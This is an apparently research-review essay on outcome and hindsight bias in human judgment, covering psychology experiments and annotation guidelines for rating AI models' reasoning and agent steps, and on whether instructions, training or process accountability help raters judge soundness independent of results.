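Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether results should count when judging a decision. Seven said no but still rated successful decisions higher. In the replication, only 44 people said that results shouldn't count, and they also rated successful decisions higher, with an average of 1.71 compared with 0.96 for unsuccessful ones. Most of the others apparently saw nothing wrong with considering the result. A developer who wants raters to judge soundness therefore can't assume that they already regard results as irrelevant.

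A physician might know something that a case description leaves out, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man chooses between $200 and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Forty people rated his decision from −30 to 30.

| What he chose | What he learned | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
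| The $200 | The gamble would have won | 9.3 |
| The $200 | The gamble would have lost | 15.1 |

Unlike the delivery van experiment, this one involved luck. Someone who judged only the decision would give both gamblers the same rating, but participants rated the loser 14 points lower. They even rated the cautious choice partly by what the man had missed. But they seem to have considered the risk too, since they rated the man who won $300 below the man who took $200.

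Another experiment contrasted good reasoning with good luck. Students in a university class imagined another student choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of them both. A red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix of red and black. In some versions, the student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after drawing a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards, but not after drawing a red one.

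Participants still preferred the lucky student. After two wins, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing, although the student who lost had reasoned better. About half the participants in each group didn't change their minds.

### Experts judging the same work

Professional reviewers show similar effects. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers judged whether the care was appropriate by their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice, which is close to what soundness means here.

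The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury became permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent one became temporary. A worse injury led to harsher judgments in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Gwendolyn Emerson and other researchers ran a comparable experiment on peer review. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes the experiment, in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals assessed a report of a medical trial. The report had two versions, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers were more likely to recommend publishing the positive version, and they gave its methods higher scores.

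Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* reports that reviewers gave the positive version of a submission an average score of 8.24 and the other version 7.53, although the methods sections were identical. Reviewers also found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the other.

The error counts suggest that a result can affect how hard a reviewer looks for faults. If the literacy pilot found a large improvement, a supervisor rating it afterwards might be slower to ask whether it had a comparison group. This is another problem for semi-myopic ratings, which supervisors give after seeing the results.

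### When people hear no result

Aiyer and colleagues point out that neither their study nor the original experiment included people who heard no result. Such people are more like someone rating a step in advance. Fleischhut, Meder and Gigerenzer included such a group in *Moral Hindsight*. They analysed answers from 671 people, each of whom judged one of six dilemmas. In one dilemma, a government could prevent famine by growing genetically modified maize, but the crop might cause allergies and destroy food chains.

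Some participants read only that description. Others also learned that the government had grown the maize and whether the harm had followed. Everyone judged whether the action was morally permissible and then estimated how likely the harm was. Those who knew the result had to make this estimate as if they didn't.

| What participants knew | Judged the action impermissible | Average estimated chance of harm |
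|---|---|---|
| The harm didn't occur | 19% | 28.5% |
| No result | 31% | 45.7% |
| The harm occurred | 43% | 61.3% |

The judgments closely followed the estimates of risk. People who heard no result gave estimates 17.2 points higher than those who knew that no harm had occurred, and the share who condemned the action was 12 points higher, or 0.70 points for each point of estimated risk. Among people who heard that harm had occurred, estimates were 15.6 points higher than among those who heard no result, and the share who condemned the action was again 12 points higher, or 0.77 points for each point of estimated risk.

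We would expect roughly this pattern if people in all three groups based their judgments on a forecast, and the result changed only the forecast. But we would also expect it if people liked good results about as much as they disliked bad ones.

The people who heard no result provide better evidence, because they had no result to like or dislike. Among them, those who thought harm more likely tended to find the action less permissible (correlation −0.32). The correlation was much stronger for the maize dilemma (−0.59) and for breast cancer screening (−0.52) than for the other four dilemmas, where it ranged from −0.16 to 0.08. The figure for each dilemma is imprecise because it comes from only about 40 people, but forecasts of harm seem to have mattered a lot for some decisions and very little for others.

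Participants also chose the main reason for their judgment. The 274 who chose a trade-off between costs and benefits judged the action more harshly after harm and more leniently after no harm. The other 397 also changed their estimates of the risk, but their moral judgments didn't change to match. This gives some support to Shah's view that people often judge actions without working out the consequences.

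This support is limited because many of those 397 people may have been forecasting something else. One reason they could choose was that the harm of doing nothing was large or likely enough to justify the action. The researchers told participants whether the side effects had occurred but never whether the famine had, so a judgment based on a forecast of famine would have looked unaffected by the result.

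### Reasoning back from results to forecasts

Suppose someone blames a farmer for ignoring the risk of a flood, and gives her 1 point of blame for every 10 percentage points of risk. If learning that a flood happened raises their estimate of the risk from 20% to 50%, their blame rises from 2 points to 5. The 2 points they would have given without that news also depend on a forecast. So if results change ratings by changing the forecast, ratings made without results depend on forecasts too. This inference requires evidence that results do change ratings in this way.

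In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń tested this with a story about a strawberry farmer whose workers live near a river. In previous years she had paid for flood protection, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other an unexpected storm floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children.

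People who read about the flood thought the farmer had less reason to expect a dry year. They agreed more strongly that she should have been aware of a substantial risk, and blamed her more. In the researchers' statistical analysis, the flood affected blame mainly by making her belief seem less reasonable, which made her seem more negligent. Once the researchers accounted for this, the flood had no significant direct effect on blame. They report that Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, had already linked blame to perceived probability and negligence, and Nobes (2023) also found that results affect blame mainly through perceived negligence.

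Such an analysis shows only how people's answers vary together, so it can't prove that one answer caused another. A further experiment is more convincing because the researchers controlled the forecast by telling everyone that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood at 5%. People who read about the flood then no longer rated the farmer as significantly more negligent than people who read about the dry year did. The difference in blame fell from 0.70 standard deviations to 0.38.

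The researchers repeated the whole series with a story about a driver who speeds through a junction. As before, stating the risk removed the effect on negligence, but it reduced the effect on blame only from 0.52 to 0.40 standard deviations. A result therefore influences blame partly by changing the forecast, though the size of that part seems to depend on the story.

In another version, people estimated the chance of a flood before they learned what happened. These estimates didn't differ between those who would later read about a flood and those who wouldn't. But when they estimated it again afterwards, the people who read about the flood gave higher figures. Across both stories, making a forecast first didn't significantly reduce how much the result affected blame. A supervisor who writes down a forecast and then watches the result would probably be influenced by the result in much the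 same way.

People judge differently when they can compare the two endings side by side. About four in five estimated nearly the same probability for two farmers with different luck, and a majority blamed them equally. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that people generally don't think the result should change their probability estimates, and that it does so by mistake when they see only one ending.

### Weaknesses in the argument

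The link between blame and forecasts depends partly on how the researchers worded their questions. People's answers about whether the farmer had good reasons to believe there would be no flood best explained how much they blamed her. That question is closer to one about soundness than to a forecast. People's estimates of the actual chance of a flood didn't separately explain their blame.

However, as with the pilot study, people need some idea of the risk to judge whether skipping the flood protection was sound. The argument therefore applies best to choices made under risk, and gives little reason to think that someone checking a factorisation is making a forecast.

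Learning the result might also lead people to make a forecast they hadn't made before. Someone might approve of the kitchens because workers deserve decent housing, and only start thinking about the chance of a flood after hearing about the deaths. In that case, the forecast would affect judgments made after learning the result but not those made in advance. The order of the questions could have had a similar effect, because Kneer and Skoczeń always asked about probability before blame.

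The correlation among people who heard no result counts against this, at least for the maize and the screening. But Fleischhut and colleagues asked for estimates after the moral judgment, so people may have picked a figure to fit the verdict they had already reached. The researchers consider this possible, but point out that in other experiments, giving people probabilities before they judged a dilemma affected their verdicts.

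Results can also affect ratings directly, without changing forecasts. The roulette wheel's odds were fixed and everyone knew them, but the gambler still got a lower rating after losing, perhaps because raters reacted emotionally to the loss. This direct effect is clearer for punishment than for blame. In the flood story, about two-thirds of the result's effect on how much punishment people wanted was direct. That could matter in training, because a rater who thinks of a low score as a penalty may be more sensitive to results than one who thinks of it as an assessment.

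A result may also be evidence of a flaw that the rater couldn't otherwise see. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of 1,000 anaesthetists made a mistake that their case notes don't mention, and that the mistake raises the chance of a permanent injury from 2% to 10%. We would expect 20 permanent injuries among the patients of those who made the mistake and 16 among the patients of the other 800. A permanent injury therefore raises the chance that the anaesthetist made the mistake from 20% to 56% (20 ÷ 36).

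Baron and Hershey accept that results are legitimate evidence about a decision when the judge knows less than the person who made it. In that situation, a reviewer who cared only about soundness would be right to lower the rating after a bad result, without forecasting anything. Baron and Hershey told participants in their medical experiments that the physician had no extra information, but they acknowledge that people may not have believed it.

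The researchers also found some evidence that results change which arguments people notice. When a physician had decided to operate, students gave more weight to the reasons for operating if the operation succeeded, and to the reasons against if the patient died. This didn't happen when the patient had made the decision, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

A difference between ratings after good and bad results is therefore weak evidence by itself that people forecast results. The experiment with the expert witness and the correlation among people who heard no result are stronger evidence, but neither suggests that everyone forecasts or that forecasts determine the whole rating.

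### What withholding the result changes

If raters never learn the result, luck can't affect the score. In the replication of the bypass case, the same decision was rated 1.1 points lower if the patient was among the unlucky 8%. Someone who rated the decision before the operation would have to give it the same score whether or not the patient turned out to be in that group. Withholding the result also prevents emotional reactions to it. Results-blind review of scientific papers is based on the same idea.

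A rater who judges decisions in advance also loses the information that results contain. Suppose people rated 100 bypass decisions after the operations and gave the average scores from the replication. With 92 successes and 8 deaths, the average would be 0.92 × 1.78 + 0.08 × 0.68 = 1.69. If the true risk were 40%, the average would fall to 1.34, even if everyone still believed the risk was 8%. Luck affects each rating made after a result, but many such ratings together can reveal a mistaken forecast. Ratings made in advance would stay the same until someone corrected the forecast.

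People still form expectations about the result when they aren't told it. In the moral dilemmas, people who heard no result put the chance of harm at 45.7% on average, but their estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Two supervisors could therefore agree that a pilot study is well designed and still rate it differently, because one expects the colleges to recruit enough learners and the other doesn't.

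## What annotation guidelines ask raters to judge

People who label steps for AI developers usually get written instructions that define a good step. These instructions show what the developer wanted to measure and how much forecasting a rater would need to do to follow them, but they don't show what a rater is thinking.

### Two early mathematics datasets

Uesato and colleagues gave each rater a grade-school word problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked which step contained the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the model could no longer reach the correct solution without undoing that step.

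The first condition is about soundness. The second requires raters to look ahead, but only to judge whether the solution is still within reach. Suppose a student has to find the exact price of seven tickets at £2.60 each and writes that a ticket costs about £3. That's true, but the student can't get from there to £18.20 without going back to the original price, so the step fails the second condition. A clumsy method that only made mistakes more likely would pass. Because the raters had a reference solution, they could often apply the second condition by comparing the student's solution with it, without predicting anything.

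Every step after the first major mistake also counted as incorrect, however well the model reasoned from there, because each label recorded whether all the steps up to that point were correct.

Raters still disagreed a lot. When the model trained to imitate worked solutions reached the correct final answer, at least one rater found a mistake in its solution 18.0% of the time, but both raters did only 4.8% of the time.

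*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the labels behind OpenAI's finding that step ratings could lead to better results. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels for steps in solutions to harder mathematics problems. A step is positive if it is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to check, and also makes progress towards the solution. It is neutral if it meets all of these criteria except progress, and negative otherwise.

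Under the full instructions, which the researchers published with the data, a step deserves the top label if a smart person might reasonably try it, even if it turns out to be the wrong direction, as long as that wasn't immediately obvious. This is close to soundness, since it depends on what the solver could have known at the time. Prospects matter when they are plainly bad, because a step that leads to an obvious dead end or goes in circles gets the bottom label.

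The instructions also ask raters to judge progress. One example problem asks for the last digit of 2 to the power of 10,000, and a model might start by listing 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The first few powers get the top label, but between the sixth and the tenth the rater should switch to the middle one, because the model should have identified the repeating pattern in the last digits by then. The later powers are as correct as the earlier ones, so only the lack of progress can explain the lower label.

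The instructions also cover clarity. A rater should be able to check a step in about 30 seconds, and if checking it would take pencil and paper, the step gets the bottom label even if it is correct. For example, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20 contains the factor 2 exactly 18 times. A step that states this without explanation may get a lower label. A step that reaches 18 by counting ten multiples of 2, five of 4, two of 8 and one of 16 is quick to check. A low label in PRM800K may therefore mean that a step was hard to follow.

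In one published example, the problem asks for the greatest common factor of that same product and 200,000. The model suggested breaking both numbers into primes and looking for the ones they share, as the reference solution does. The rater marked the suggestion neutral. Someone rating how likely it was to lead to the correct answer would presumably have scored it higher, though this is only one label.

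Lightman and colleagues showed raters the correct final answer but no reference solution. They thought the answer would help raters sort out their own misunderstandings, while a full solution might bias them towards one method. In the phase that produced about 95% of the labels, the researchers mostly chose solutions that an automatic grader had rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Only 13.2% of the solutions in that phase reached the correct answer, so raters could expect most of them to contain a mistake.

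In the first phase, raters labelled several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive one, or from a neutral one if none were positive. Solutions often got stuck in a series of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made very slow progress. Yet when the researchers later used their automatic grader to choose between finished solutions, it worked best if they counted neutral steps as positive, since a wasted step matters less once the solution is complete.

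### The four first steps under both definitions

The table below shows how the four ways to start solving x² − 5x + 6 = 0 would be rated under the two definitions. The last column repeats the invented figures for an average student's chance of reaching the right answer.

| First step | Major mistake? | PRM800K label | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor into (x − 2)(x − 3) | No | Positive | 0.95 |
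| Multiply through by x | No | Neutral or negative | 0.30 |
| "Prime factors of 6" | Yes | Negative | 0.95 |
| Factor into (x − 1)(x − 6) | Yes | Negative | 0.05 |

Multiplying through by x introduces no false statement, and a student can still solve the new equation, test the three answers and discard 0, so it is not a major mistake. In PRM800K it would be neutral at best, because it is technically valid but a poor suggestion. A strict rater could mark it negative as an unreasonable step for this problem, and would have a stronger case if the student did it twice.

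The false rule about prime factors is as likely to give the right answer as the correct factoring, but it fails under both definitions. A rater who follows either definition and notices the error doesn't need to consider whether the step will lead to the right answer. That matters only for sound steps, which can get a lower label if they are unlikely to lead to it.

### Steps by agents that use tools

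Definitions for agents refer to the goal more directly. In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) had people rate the steps of a model that answered questions with tools such as web search, a calculator and a source of weather data. A step was correct if it was a reasonable action towards the final answer, and incorrect if it was not, or if it was nonsensical or wrong. Raters rewrote each step they marked incorrect, and the model continued from their version.

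These raters didn't have the final answer when they started, because they and the model were working it out together. They had to look ahead to some extent to judge whether a step would be useful in work they were supervising. But they didn't need to predict how well the model would do alone, since they would repair its later mistakes. This resembles the safest of Farquhar and colleagues' options, in which supervisors predict how they would finish the task themselves.

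With only two labels, raters also couldn't mark a step as harmless but pointless. The same is true of CUAStepBench, a newer collection of steps by computer-using agents. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) reports that every step in it has a binary human label.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses three labels for 8,509 steps by agents that searched for information, called software tools and held long conversations with users. A step gets +1 if it is factually correct and clearly advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but has little or unclear effect, and −1 if it is wrong or counterproductive. The researchers included the 0 label so that agents wouldn't lose marks for necessary exploration.

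Under this definition, a step's label depends partly on luck. If an agent requests a valid web page and gets an error through no fault of its own, the step is neutral, though the same request could have earned +1 had the page loaded. The decision was equally good in both cases, as it was for the two roulette gamblers who differed only in whether they won.

When a step contains an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. For example, if the literacy agent copies some test scores wrongly and then averages the copied numbers correctly, both steps get −1.

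Two experts labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Given how often they used each label, they would have agreed on about 53% by chance. They had the official solutions, along with labels suggested by three language models, but the researchers told them to check every step themselves. When a separate group relabelled 100 runs without the models' suggestions, its labels matched the originals 84.06% of the time.

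The raters judged some steps differently from the final result. On one set of tool-calling tasks, they marked 64.3% of the steps in failed runs as correct. On a set of questions that required combining several facts, they marked 14.0% of the steps in successful runs as incorrect. They could still have been forecasting, since someone who predicted results could also approve of the early steps in a run that later went wrong.

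Fan and colleagues' prompt for automated graders included a rule against hindsight bias, telling them to judge each step on the information available at that point. The prompt doesn't show whether such a rule would change how people rate. Reading later steps can also be a fair way to find a mistake. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a false step may look fine given everything before it and become apparent only through its consequences. In the greatest common factor problem, the model wrote that 200,000 is 2⁹ × 5⁴, an error a hurried rater could easily miss. It then concluded that the greatest common factor was 320,000, which can't divide 200,000, so something earlier must be wrong.

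*CORA* (2026) describes stricter rules for Phone-Harm, a dataset of actions proposed by phone agents. Raters may use only the user's goal, what is on the screen and the proposed action, not later screens, later actions or the final result. But an action counts as harmful if it would violate the user's goal or materially advance an unsafe outcome, such as revealing private information. Raters therefore have to predict results, but the actual results can't affect their ratings, which is the combination Shah defends.

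Under the labelling checklist in *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), an action fails if it could reasonably lead to a security violation that the user's task didn't call for. If the rater is unsure whether an action helps, it should usually pass as long as it could plausibly support the task. A rater who followed this checklist would think harder about what might go wrong than about how likely the agent was to succeed.

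The table sorts the conditions in each definition of an acceptable step by kind. Where guidelines have three labels, it uses the definition of the positive one. A dash means the definition has no condition of that kind.

| Labels used by | Soundness | Prospects | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | States nothing incorrect | Solution still reachable without undoing the step | – |
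| Lightman and colleagues | Correct, reasonable and appropriate | Progresses towards the solution | Easy to check |
| Nath and colleagues | Not nonsensical or wrong | Reasonable action towards the answer | – |
| Fan and colleagues | Factually correct | Clearly advances the task | – |
| *CORA* | Keeps to the user's goal | Doesn't advance an unsafe outcome | – |
| *When Actions Go Off-Task* | Has a reason in the context; doesn't follow deceptive instructions | Doesn't risk an unwanted security violation | – |

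Every definition in the table depends in some way on what a step might lead to, but none reduces the label to a probability of success. Several of the conditions about prospects are easy to apply when the task is short. A rater can see at once whether a search returned something useful, but not whether the literacy agent's six-month pilot will. Under Fan and colleagues' definition, a rater who hasn't seen the pilot's results might give it 0, because its effect on the task is still unclear. Much worthwhile research would get the same label when first proposed. Nath and colleagues' raters could mark the pilot correct as a reasonable action, but they would need some idea of what it was likely to achieve.

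### Where human labels and forecasts part

Instructions show only what raters should do. One way to test what their labels measure is to compare them with rollout labels, which are automatic scores of how often a model's continuations from a step reach the right answer. Rollout labels are forecasts by design, so if human labels matched them on every kind of step, that would support the view that raters forecast results.

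Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. Their soft rollout label is the share of continuations that reach that answer, while under their hard label a step counts as good if at least one does. They also labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. The hard labels matched the hand labels 86% of the time with four continuations, but the match got worse with more.

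For example, only 5% of continuations recover from the wrong factoring into (x − 1)(x − 6), so the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. With 16 continuations the chance is 56%, so a step that any careful rater would reject is more likely than not to count as good. The soft labels didn't have this problem, and came closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew.

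A match of 86% is weak evidence for forecasting, because both views predict close agreement on easy problems, where a step's soundness usually matches whether the final answer is right. Similarly, Uesato and colleagues found that an automatic grader trained only on whether final answers were right gave scores that agreed more closely with human step labels than with the outcome labels it had learned from. They warned that this might be specific to their word problems.

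Zhang and colleagues found that a grader trained on human labels was better at locating errors than one trained on rollout labels, and the difference was clearer on harder problems. The scores below, given out of 100 for each set of test problems, combine how often a grader found the first error and how often it correctly marked a solution as having none.

| Test problems | Trained on human labels | Trained on rollout labels |
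|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 68.2 | 74.0 |
| Harder school mathematics (MATH) | 62.6 | 47.3 |
| Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench) | 50.7 | 19.4 |
| Olympiad problems (Omni-MATH) | 44.3 | 19.8 |

The rollout labels were slightly better for the easiest problems and much worse for the others. On Omni-MATH, the grader trained on them recognised 54.4% of the error-free solutions, compared with 86.3% for the other grader. A likely reason is that a model often fails a hard problem even after a sound step, so the step gets a low forecast, while a person who checks the step itself has no reason to mark it down.

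Zhang and colleagues also tested graders on solutions that reach the right answer despite an error, like the one that used the rule about prime factors. A grader trained on PRM800K located the error in 28.2% of 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems and 50.0% of 94 to MATH problems. A grader trained on the rollout labels from *Math-Shepherd* located it in 1.2% and 9.6%, respectively. Judging soundness and forecasting results should differ most on these solutions, and the grader trained on human labels did much better on them.

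However, this is indirect evidence about the raters. The two training sets contained different solutions, and PRM800K consisted mostly of solutions with wrong answers that an earlier grader had rated highly. Training on these could have made any grader stricter.

In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) compared human labels with forecasts more directly. For 1,000 human-labeled steps from PRM800K, they estimated each step's contribution, which is the chance of success after the step divided by the chance from the start of the problem. People had more often marked steps with higher contributions correct, so the labels and forecasts are clearly related. But some steps marked wrong still led to right answers, and some marked correct lowered the chance of success. The researchers suggest that some errors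 do little harm, while unconventional reasoning can make a model that has to continue from it more likely to fail.

Dividing the chance of success after a step by the initial chance matters for hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time from the start, 12% of the time after a sound step and 3% of the time after an error. Someone who required a 50% chance of success would reject both steps. Dividing by the initial 10% gives the steps contributions of 1.2 and 0.3, so Sun and colleagues, who set the limit at 0.5, would accept the first and reject the second.

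Zhang and colleagues dealt with the same problem differently. They tried several cutoffs and got the best results by calling a step wrong only if none of eight continuations reached the right answer. This criterion is much like Uesato and colleagues' question of whether the solution is still reachable. Both adjustments make the automatic label depend less on how likely the model is to succeed, and both teams found that this made the label better for training graders.

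The simplest explanation for the human labels in mathematics is that raters mostly followed the instructions and looked for errors. The labels don't look like forecasts of how the model will do. They don't look like forecasts for a perfect solver either, because a perfect solver would recover from every mistake, giving all four first steps the same chance of success.

They were well placed to do so because they had the right answer and could check most steps in under a minute. For the literacy pilot, nobody could look up the answer, and producing rollout labels to compare with the rater's judgment would require repeating a six-month study many times from the same starting point.

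## Whether instructions and accountability can separate soundness from expected success

Someone rating the literacy pilot lacks most of the advantages the mathematics raters had. A developer could still tell raters to judge only soundness, train them to do it, or make them explain their scores. Researchers have tried all three, though mostly on simpler tasks than judging a research plan.

### Asking about the decision instead of the luck

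The most direct test is in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, where Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues used the delivery van again and tried to change what people based their choices on. In one experiment they added tunnels to the map. A van that enters one comes out of another at random, at no cost, which is a good gamble when the destination is far away and a bad one when it is close.

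Once luck is involved, a good decision can leave the van badly placed. Regret, the expected reward that a decision gives up, is the same wherever the van comes out. The researchers contrast it with the change in expected return, which gives credit for lucky results:

change in expected return = partial return + V(end) − V(start)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a van near its destination has an expected score of 47 points if it stays on the road. The tunnel is equally likely to take it to a place worth 49 points or one worth 35, so entering is worth 42 on average.

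| What the van did | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the road | 0 | 0 |
| Entered the tunnel and was lucky | 47 − 42 = 5 | 49 − 47 = 2 |
| Entered the tunnel and was unlucky | 47 − 42 = 5 | 35 − 47 = −12 |

Someone who judged by the change in expected return would prefer the lucky van to the one on the road, even though entering the tunnel was a mistake. Someone who judged by regret would prefer the van on the road to both others, but would still need to forecast, because regret depends on expected reward. The tunnels therefore test whether people can ignore luck, which is easier than ignoring expected results altogether.

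Three groups of 10 people each compared pairs of clips on the map with tunnels. One group was asked a neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", and another was asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers hoped the second question would make people judge by regret, but regret predicted that group's choices no better than the neutral group's. It was correct for 61.2% of choices, compared with 65.9% for the neutral question, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

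The last group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up. The change in expected return predicted 69.4% of their choices, compared with 67.8% for the neutral question, again not a significant difference. By another measure, though, the question moved people significantly closer to regret, which the researchers hadn't intended. Developers therefore can't assume that rewording a question will have the effect the wording suggests.

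### Showing, training and asking

The other experiments used maps without luck, where regret and the change in expected return always rank the same clip higher. The researchers tried to make people judge either by regret or by partial return, the reward collected within the clip. The table shows how many choices each measure correctly predicted without and with the intervention.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
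|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figure beside each clip | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Trained people to work it out | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Trained people, then gave them a new task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed only the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the figures worked well even though nobody told participants to use them. But a developer can do this only if they already know the correct reward for everything, in which case they wouldn't need raters.

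Training was nearly as effective. Participants learned to calculate the figure, studied an example and practised on 12 pairs with feedback. In some pairs, the two measures favoured different clips, so participants could see when they were using the wrong measure.

The partial return group is the most relevant here, because the researchers explicitly told its members not to base their choice of path on how much the van was likely to score later. They mostly managed this, and continued to do so in a new task with a spaceship and different rewards. People can therefore keep a forecast out of a rating if they have something else to judge by. This group had an easy substitute, though, since adding up coins and fuel costs is much simpler than judging whether a study is well designed.

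They also didn't much like the rule, rating it an average of 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), while the regret group rated theirs 6.3. Raters told to ignore where a step leads may follow the instruction while thinking it gives the wrong answer.

Since there was no luck on these maps, the researchers taught the regret group a simpler version of regret, in which participants chose the path with the "biggest possible final score". The training taught them to make this forecast more consistently, but not to judge soundness.

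The training also failed to carry over to the spaceship task. The researchers suspect that participants were tired after learning a difficult calculation and then a new set of rules. They found it harder to concentrate than the partial return group did, and rated their own ability to do the calculation lower. They also had less room to improve, because regret already predicted 72.9% of the choices of people without the training. Still, a developer who trained raters on short tasks and then had them rate six-month studies would need the training to carry over much further.

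Changing only the question had a modest effect for partial return and none for regret. The groups were small, so a few unusual people could have shifted these results. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 participants in the question experiment for failing a test of comprehension or attention. The researchers chose the wording by voting on their own suggestions, and they acknowledge that other questions might work better.

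### Having to explain a judgment

Another approach is to tell raters that they will have to explain how they reached their scores. Psychologists call this process accountability, as opposed to outcome accountability, which means having to answer for results. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that laboratory studies, including those in a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, have tended to favour process accountability. In a 1996 study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, for example, it led to better-calibrated probabilities, so events people called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. In other experiments it made people less inclined to keep putting money into a failing project.

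One explanation is that process accountability is less stressful, because people feel safe as long as they can defend how they decided. It also focuses them on how to decide well, whereas telling them to get good results gives them no guidance.

But these benefits may depend on people not knowing what the evaluator wants to hear. In most of the experiments that Patil and colleagues review, participants who had to justify their process didn't know what the evaluator considered a good one. They had to find reasons that almost anyone would accept, which encouraged them to consider more than one side. If people know which procedures the evaluator approves of, they can safely follow those, even if they are poor procedures.

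In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. For accountability to help, people need to know, before they decide, that they will have to answer to someone they respect whose views they don't know, and they mustn't feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

Suppose a rater knows that the developer likes comparison groups. The safest response to any pilot without one is a low score, because nobody will question it. The rater would then mark down even the small recruitment pilot, which doesn't need a comparison group. A rater who didn't know the developer's preferences would have more reason to ask what the pilot was for.

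A developer has to tell raters what counts as sound, but it can do so without telling them which verdict it expects on a particular step. It can also choose a reviewer who hasn't expressed an opinion on that step.

Different raters may also have different people in mind when they justify themselves. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, gives the example of an advertising agency, where someone in the research department is likely to favour quantitative analysis and someone in the creative department is likely to favour empathy and personal judgment. Having to justify their decisions can make each of them rely more on their own group's approach, which makes it harder for them to agree. A statistician and a reading teacher who had to justify their ratings of the literacy pilot might likewise disagree more.

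### When explaining helps and when it only sounds better

Process accountability seems to help most when people can consider each clue separately and add up their effects. In *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (2011), De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga found that people held accountable for their process did better than those held accountable for their results on simpler tasks, where each clue contributed a fixed amount to the right answer. Process accountability had no such advantage when the effect of one clue depended on the others.

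Raters can score some features of a pilot study separately but need to judge others together. They can award separate points for a suitable reading test and a proper consent form. But in a study of whether tutoring works, a large sample is worth much less without a comparison group, so raters can't score sample size and design separately and add the scores.

The benefit may not be reliable even for the simpler tasks. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) had people rate how poisonous imaginary bugs were, from 0 to 50, based on features such as leg length and the number of spots. Some participants had to explain 20 of their 250 practice estimates well enough for another person to reproduce them.

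In an experiment where the features interacted, people who had explained their estimates were off by 6.2 points in the final test, compared with 5.5 for those who hadn't. In another experiment, where each feature counted separately, the figures were 6.2 and 5.8. The researchers' analysis favoured explaining having no effect on accuracy in either case. Explaining did make people less confident in the estimates they had to explain. Everyone also learned the correct answer after each practice estimate, which may have taught them more than explaining could. Someone rating a six-month pilot would not get such feedback for a long time.

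The largest experiment of this kind was a forecasting tournament. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) followed 1,850 people through ten months and 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All of them received the same training in good forecasting habits, such as checking how often similar events had happened before.

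The researchers judged one group only on accuracy and another on process. Half of the process score depended on activity, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they included in their explanations. For the other half, forecasters outside the experiment rated how useful the explanations were and how well they applied the training. The researchers judged a further group equally on accuracy and process.

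The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. The table gives the score for each group's average forecast and how often readers changed their own forecasts after seeing an explanation from that group.

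| What people had to answer for | Brier score | Explanations that changed a reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Accuracy and process | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

People held accountable for their process put in extra effort, which made their explanations the most persuasive, but their forecasts were the least accurate. About 85% of the changes readers made to their forecasts after reading an explanation were improvements, whichever group wrote it. When explanations from the process group changed readers' forecasts, they improved them no more than the other groups' explanations did.

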